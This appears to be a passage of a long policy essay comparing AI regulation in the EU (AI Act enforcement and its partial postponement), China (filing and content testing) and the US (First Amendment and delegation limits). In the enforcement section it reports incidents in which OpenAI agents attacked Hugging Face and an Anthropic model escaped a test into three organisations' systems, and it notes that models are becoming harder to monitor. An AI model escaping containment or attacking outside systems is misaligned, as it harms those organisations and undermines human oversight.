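The new Congress meets on 3 January and the truce expires a week later, so it will be hard to tell which of the two led to any burst of legislation early in the year. The votes of Republicans who serve in both the old and new Congresses will be better evidence than the number of bills that pass.

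## Binding rules and their delay in the European Union

The United States has had a rival to fear all along, so American evidence cannot show how a large government would treat AI companies without one. The European Union (EU) comes closer to that situation. Its members worry about depending on American and Chinese technology, but the EU is not trying to lead the world in military AI. In 2024 it passed the AI Act, a binding law with heavy fines. Two years later it postponed a large part of the law, and the postponement took effect six days before that part was due to apply.

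### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The Act regulates most AI by its use, so software that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than a spam filter. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* that the law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

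This threshold is a tenth of California's, so about 3,200 of the chips in the earlier example could reach it in 90 days.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. California's SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own safety plans, but the EU requires them to reduce systemic risks whatever their plans say.

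According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission may demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It may also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $510 million, while the fine for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million.

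In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed this out on 11 September 2026 after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These rules are stricter than a disclosure duty but looser than licensing. A developer may release a model without prior approval, and the Commission has to find a problem and act after the release. The Act does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

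The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and who refused it

Article 55 is short and leaves much open, such as how soon "without undue delay" is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

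A developer that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it would accept from its models. It must then assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people. It may continue developing a model, or release it, only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles the ban on risky releases that California and New York dropped, though here too the company judges the risks itself. The chapter also sets deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The developer must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the AI Office within five days. California requires a report of the same theft only if someone is killed or injured.

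OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Article 55 applies to a company even if it refuses to sign the Code, which limits what it gains by refusing. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other developers must convince the Commission that their own means of complying are adequate.

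### How Brussels came to postpone part of the Act

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind America in productivity largely because it had so few big technology companies, and he blamed this partly on regulation. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above the computing threshold.

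In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, took up the complaint and asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to delay both the duties on general-purpose models, which were a month away, and the rules for high-risk uses. Regnier replied that there would be no pause.

American officials also pressed the EU over its digital rules. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In April the American mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

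In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, still opposed a delay, though she stressed that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready in time (MLex, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules that month. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed one.

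High-risk uses of AI are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as scoring exams, screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission wanted to delay the rules for these uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament replaced this condition with fixed dates in the position it adopted by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the final law took effect on 27 July.

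| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

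The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it, as the original Act required.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave an administrative reason for the delay, saying that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is at least partly true, since a company cannot easily build to a standard that does not exist. But lateness alone would justify a delay only until the standards arrived, which was roughly what the Commission had proposed. Legislators instead chose fixed dates,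 citing predictability, so companies may wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready well before then. The Commission had also promoted the whole package as a way to make Europe more competitive, according to Finance Connect's *EU agrees simplified AI rules to boost innovation and competitiveness* (2026), so the administrative and economic motives probably reinforced each other.

### Enforcement since August 2026

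The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One was whether a company runs its models in an environment the models cannot escape.

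That question arose because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had escaped a test and entered the systems of three organisations. Euractiv, which also published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, reported that OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. In California, the same attack fell below the reporting threshold.

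Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

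On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So in its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had not fined a developer or restricted a model. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

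The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may be a bigger obstacle, because it leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

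The EU's rules can more easily reach a model that has finished testing and is in use inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers to questions, says that some models count as being on the market even if a company uses them only for its own internal processes, and that these include models with systemic risk. It is less clear whether the rules apply when the company and its computers are in California. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, the rules would miss much of the internal work that worries Amodei most.

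European critics think the Commission has been too timid. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party group as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, three advocacy groups urged European leaders to use every power in the Act, including removing models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office is also short of staff.

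### Economic rivalry without a military race

The EU's experience suggests that governments can regulate AI while others race. The EU imposed binding duties on frontier developers during the rivalry between America and China, and kept them when companies and American officials objected. These duties are stricter than anything California, New York or Congress has enacted. They did not drive the developers away, although some products reached Europe late or in reduced form.

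The postponement supports the opposite point, that a government may weaken its rules to help its economy even when it expects no military loss from keeping them. But the postponed rules concern hiring, credit, policing and regulated products, and would have done little to stop OpenAI or Google from cutting tests short to beat a rival. The EU left the rules that bear on racing unchanged, even though Draghi had criticised them and the companies had asked in their letter to delay them too.

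One likely reason is that the costs fall on different companies. The duties on frontier models fall mostly on American developers, while the high-risk rules fall on thousands of European banks, manufacturers and software firms. To take invented numbers, suppose a rule brings a region's residents benefits worth 4 and costs companies 10, and the government counts only the costs that fall at home. The rule is worth 3 to the government if a tenth of the costs fall at home, and −4 if four fifths do. The government keeps the rule only while its own companies bear less than two fifths of the costs.

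Consistent with this explanation, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models in November 2023, while the Act was being drafted, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a young developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Binding rules survived, but two small companies had been enough to turn the EU's three largest economies against them. The United States has several much larger AI companies, so Washington would probably be less strict than the EU even if it stopped worrying about China.

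American pressure makes the European case harder to interpret. Washington largely targeted the rules that affect American companies, and the EU kept its duties on frontier models, so Washington does not seem to have got what it most wanted. The pressure may still have discouraged stricter measures. On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, according to Uuk's summary, *The New York Times* reported that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

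Those geopolitical consequences are a reason not to treat the EU as free of superpower rivalry. It depends on America for much of its defence and most of its advanced AI, and a tariff threat from Washington can reflect America's contest with China as well as the interests of American companies. If that contest eased, Brussels might meet less resistance to a pacing rule, but it would still have to consider whether European businesses could compete with foreign companies whose models improved faster.

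The Commission has so far sought partners before going further alone. The EU has backed a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Virkkunen is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. After the American midterms, von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.

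## How China binds its own AI companies

China began regulating AI seriously in 2021, without waiting for other countries to join it and while its relations with America were poor. Since 2023 its internet regulator has in effect decided which generative AI services the Chinese public may use. China is therefore the best example of a state that restrains its AI companies at home while competing abroad. How much the example proves depends on which of the companies' activities the state restrains.

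### From filing to approval

The regime grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or goods a user sees. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation published at Stanford University, shows that these rules required little before launch. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to file details of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching it. If the papers were complete, the regulator had 30 working days to issue a filing number.

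The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended this procedure to AI that produces text, images or other content. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services that can influence public opinion. It does not explicitly require companies to wait for an answer before launching, but in practice they had to, so the filing became in effect a licence. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that developers must register and test their models before release, and that some waited several months for permission.

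A company that only connects its app to a model already on file can take an easier route and register the app with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, 955 apps and functions had registered this way and 1,245 services had completed the full filing, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The number of full filings has grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives 64 for December 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The regulator accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures leave out refusals, abandoned applications and waiting times, so they don't show how many services never reached the public.

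### The questions a model must pass

A company may test its own model or hire someone else to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, describes how to run the test. The company first writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and damage to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice.

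Staff then put at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

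These pass marks are averages, which suit content control better than protection against a catastrophe. Suppose the bank holds 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on incitement to overthrow the system. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5 percent and pass easily. The regulator would probably notice such a failure anyway. But if the 50 questions were about making a biological weapon, a model that answered them all would still pass.

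The regulator can also check models itself. The 2022 rules provide for official security assessments with deadlines for fixing problems, and the 2023 measures require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Sheehan describes years of frequent meetings in which officials worked out test procedures with companies and reviewed the results.

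If a company breaks the 2023 measures, officials can warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Fines fall under other laws. The 2022 rules allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for failing to file an algorithm, a trivial sum for a large developer. Losing access to customers is a much greater threat. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the regulator may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps and says that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. The founder of one service, Alien Chat, has faced criminal prosecution over pornography that its AI generated.

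The measures also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. This partly solves the problem of foreign substitutes that worries Koonin, since most Chinese customers cannot easily switch to an American chatbot when a Chinese one is delayed.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025 a standard that Tech Jacks Solutions lists as mandatory has required companies to label AI-generated content. Two months later *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) turned the committee's test document into a national standard and kept its minimum of 2,000 questions and 90 percent pass mark. The new standard is formally only a recommendation, though one of its purposes is to support the filing system. The organisations that drafted it included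 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which have to pass the test themselves.

In late 2025, China's regulator was planning rules for AI services that imitate human companions, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The Chambers guide reports that these services must now undergo a security assessment when they reach certain sizes, such as one million registered users. In September 2026, China published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers AI agents and open-weight models, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The earlier versions were non-binding guidance.

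In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The draft would ban the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict the export of those that help find flaws in software. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. The commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control. But companies would need no export licence to sell foreigners access to a restricted model over the internet, and they would get a licence almost automatically for technology they published openly.

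China still has no single national law on AI. In early November its planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises press reports of planned safety standards that would apply from a system's development onwards. The government has not announced a text or a date for these standards.

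### What the regime leaves alone

Legal scholars Zou and Zhang say the 2023 measures target services offered to the public, and above all the safety of their content. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use an unfiled model to help build a stronger one.

| Activity | What the Chinese rules require |
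|---|---|
| Offering a chatbot to the mainland public | Security assessment and filing |
| Connecting an app to a filed model | Local registration |
| Training a model for public use | Lawful sources and filtered data, with no limit on speed or capability |
| Using a model only inside the company | Nothing under the 2023 measures |
| Transferring listed AI technology abroad | Registration since October 2026, with bans and licences planned |

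Catastrophic risk has a small and uncertain place in these rules. The 2024 test document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these dangers. The warning does not appear in the 2025 standard's requirements or list of risks.

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said that the Chinese government did not seem to check new models for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. One contributor noted that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 apparently without close scrutiny, but added that developers talk informally with regulators and might seek their approval for a more dangerous model. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.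 Companies give their security assessments to the regulator, which need not publish them, so the other models may have had some testing, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

Both sides of the argument about rivalry can cite this pattern. Competition with America did not stop Beijing from imposing something close to licensing once it feared losing control of what people read. But Beijing left research and training, which the competition depends on, almost free of limits on speed or capability. It may have done so because it feared falling behind, or because it did not think frontier models were dangerous enough to slow down.

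### Sheehan's argument

In an article published the day after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, Sheehan argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with America in that time. When the rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. He does not credit the rules with China's progress. He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than regulation, and that American companies have recently regained some of their advantage because they have more capital and computing power.

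Sheehan also thinks China's way of regulating limited the burden on companies. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, reused tools from earlier rules, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. In 2022 officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but they learned through repeated testing, and enforcement became more reasonable.

His evidence refutes the claim that any serious regulation must make a country fall behind. It cannot show that regulation slowed Chinese companies only slightly, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. Suppose a developer started 18 months behind and, without rules, would now be five months behind. If the rules delayed it by three months, it is now eight months behind. An observer would see that it had gained ten months and might conclude that the rules had not slowed it.

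The rules had drawbacks by Sheehan's own account. Some companies waited months for permission, and others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses. The successful developers that people now cite are those that stayed. A company that left might have failed anyway, and its engineers may have done useful work in industry, but a list of approved services would not include what it might have built.

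Catching up is also easier than leading. Chinese developers could learn from published research and American models, and this may have offset much of the delay caused by regulation. An American company at the frontier has less to copy, so the same delay might hurt it more.

Sheehan's explanation for China's success also limits how far his argument applies. If computing power and talent decide who leads, a content test that affects neither should do little harm. But a pacing rule might directly restrict the use of computing power, so China's experience does not show that a country could adopt one without much harm. Sheehan does not claim that it does. He compares China's rules with Trump's order and the other American proposals then under serious consideration, most of which he thought would be much less burdensome.

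### The campaign against platform companies

The Chinese state has imposed far harsher restraints on its technology industry. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, two days before shares in his payments company Ant Group were due to start trading, the authorities halted the sale. The offering would have raised more than $34 billion, the most ever. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, regulators began a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app.

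Chinese officials did not need a new law to stop Ant, and the company had no realistic chance of overturning the decision in court. The officials acted during a bitter dispute with America over trade and technology, even though the companies they punished were among China's strongest competitors abroad. No American company has faced such abrupt action from its own government over AI, except perhaps Anthropic in June 2026.

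The campaign did not last. In late April 2022, as growth faltered, the Communist Party's Politburo promised to support platform companies. China's economy grew only 0.4 percent year on year in the second quarter, and in December the leadership called on these companies to create jobs and compete internationally. Didi paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan in 2022, and its app returned to the app stores the following January.

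Covid lockdowns slowed growth that spring much more than the campaign did. Regulators had also obtained many of the changes they wanted, so the reversal was not simply a defeat for them. But the reversal suggests that commercial interests can weaken restraint even where companies cannot fund election campaigns, since the government wanted the jobs and growth that the companies provided. One ChinaTalk contributor thinks Xi also learned from the regulatory campaign that he cannot rely on the state itself to produce technological breakthroughs. The contributor therefore considers tighter regulation of AI companies more likely than a state takeover.

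### Enforcement from day to day

Enforcing a rule on thousands of AI services is harder than halting one famous share offering. AI companies file or register through the regulator's local offices, and local officials have reason to protect firms that bring investment and prestige to their region. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield their factories. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed the local governments.

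There is little evidence that local offices are equally lenient with AI companies, but there are signs that compliance is uneven. Mills reports that in 2026 the regulator punished two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. ByteDance is large enough to know the rules well, so the case shows that the regulator does punish big companies and that they still break simple rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

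A limit on training or internal use would be harder to enforce than a labelling rule, because anyone can look for a label. Officials would need to inspect data centres and understand what they found. A ChinaTalk contributor points out that everyone in China with the expertise to brief the government on AI also has a stake in the race.

### What a democracy could copy

Much of the Chinese regulator's strength comes from powers that an elected government lacks or would not want. A company that cannot expect courts to protect it will often obey an informal request. In the United States, a developer can sue, and the constitution would be very unlikely to allow officials to demand approved answers about politics. The US government would also find it harder to shut out foreign models, so users switching to them from regulated domestic models would be a bigger problem.

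Sheehan's point about learning applies better to the United States. American officials could learn from regular testing at CAISI what to require and which demands waste time. Congress could also copy China's habit of passing narrow rules and revising them, though it would do this more slowly than Chinese officials unless it let an agency update technical details.

Courts and elections make restraint harder to impose, but they may also make it last longer. Chinese leaders were able to end the platform campaign without a vote, and they could drop a limit on AI development the same way if growth slowed again. An American president would normally need Congress to repeal a statutory pacing rule, but could enforce it weakly in the meantime.

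## Constitutional limits on licensing or pausing AI development in the United States

An American AI company could challenge a rule in court by arguing that it violates freedom of speech, that whoever issued it had no power to do so, or that the government must pay for the losses it causes. No American statute yet requires a licence to build a frontier model, so lawyers have to reason from cases about encryption software, steel mills, pork and lakeside building plots.

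### Disclosure duties and compelled speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to companies as well as people. It also limits the government's power to make someone speak, so a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan raises a free speech question.

Whether a law survives a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on which test a judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech such as advertising, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's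 advertisements. It lets the government require businesses to make purely factual and uncontroversial statements if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Judges used to apply *Zauderer* to most disclosure laws, and most of those laws survived. Outcomes have been harder to predict since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks they posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. Courts have rejected cancer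 warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The closest a court has come to ruling on a frontier AI law was in March 2026, in xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*. The judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

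Some parts of California's SB 53 are easier to defend in court than AB 2013, and others are harder. The safety plans that companies publish under it mostly describe their own policies, and the judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies. Risk assessments are harder to defend because they require judgments about a danger on which experts disagree. Sending them to officials in confidence would not necessarily help, since the children's law did not require companies to publish their reports either. But SB 53 lets each company state its own view of the danger, so most of the law should survive. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie each disclosure to a product.

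The mildest type of rule thus raises an obvious free-speech problem. A cap on computing power is much more severe, but it doesn't require or forbid any particular words.

### Algorithms, weights and training

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which could include posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code, the text that people write, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They did not extend this protection to object code, the version that runs on a machine. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

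In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but told judges to consider what the code can do as well as what it expresses. A government may therefore have more freedom to restrict a program that breaks into computers than an article about how such programs work.

A model's trained parameters, or weights, look more like object code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. Scher, who also co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours strict limits, but three law professors who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 reached a similar conclusion. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) point out that nobody writes or can read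 a model's weights. They compare a safety limit to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view and argues that a company expresses itself, much as an editor does, when it chooses training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. On this view, a limit on training would restrict the making of speech. The Supreme Court has some sympathy for such claims. In 1983, for example, it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

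Even if a court accepted Barthold's comparison, a cap on training compute would apply regardless of what the finished model might output. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule, and preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest. A ban on publishing weights is somewhat riskier because it stops people from sharing something that researchers study. A ban on publishing algorithms or scientific papers would be much harder to defend.

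### What courts have made of model outputs

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot's output was speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company, which lets people talk with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of such conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit, and Conway did let it invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

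People who express themselves with AI have a stronger claim. Christopher Kohls used an AI-generated voice to parody Kamala Harris and challenged two California laws on election deepfakes. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, according to *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed. Here’s the Autopsy* (2026), published by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls. The judge struck down one law on free speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that limits online platforms' liability for what their users post.

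*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the best Supreme Court precedent for developers. The majority said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choices to AI. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a California judge held in August 2026 that personalised feeds for minors only reflected the users' own interests and were not speech.

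Salib and colleagues think a general-purpose model is even less like an editor, because its makers design it to say almost anything, including things they do not know or believe. Barthold answers that readers have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Mark and Scher take a middle position, treating a model's output as an amplified form of the user's own speech.

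A safety rule can avoid much of this dispute by targeting a dangerous ability, for example by testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Salib and colleagues accept that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. Rules that tell companies which values a model should have are the most likely to fail. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the documents in which developers set out those values would raise First Amendment problems.

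### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts are especially hostile to such restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though American troops were still fighting there.

If a model's weights or outputs count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model is a prior restraint, but it could still be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censorship board must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film is not protected speech. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI could meet the standards for this kind of administrative restraint.

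The licensing body would need published criteria and deadlines. Salib and colleagues expect a court to stop an agency that rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or set standards that no model could meet. But they think a state could refuse a model that helped testers design a new biological weapon, even if nobody yet knew how to fix the fault. Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model, follows the *Freedman* approach more closely than the licensing bills in Congress do.

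Mark and Scher also consider letting the government classify AI research as secret, as it does with nuclear research. They expect serious trouble, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979, a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

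### What Congress can do and a president cannot do alone

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court reads this power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growers could collectively affect the national market. Frontier training is an easier case because a developer buys chips across state lines, spends billions of dollars and sells to customers everywhere. Congress could therefore probably regulate even a model intended only for internal use. Federal law already requires licences for nuclear reactors and approval for new drugs.

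Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. Licensing or pausing frontier AI would almost certainly be such a matter. Agencies also have less room to rely on unclear statutes since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what it means.

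Neither doctrine stops Congress from delegating decisions explicitly. A statute could list the dangers to weigh and authorize the Commerce secretary to limit yearly growth in training compute. Mark and Scher think the main obstacle to licensing would then be slow procedure. An agency normally has to propose a rule, take comments and answer them, and developers may have changed their methods by the time it finishes.

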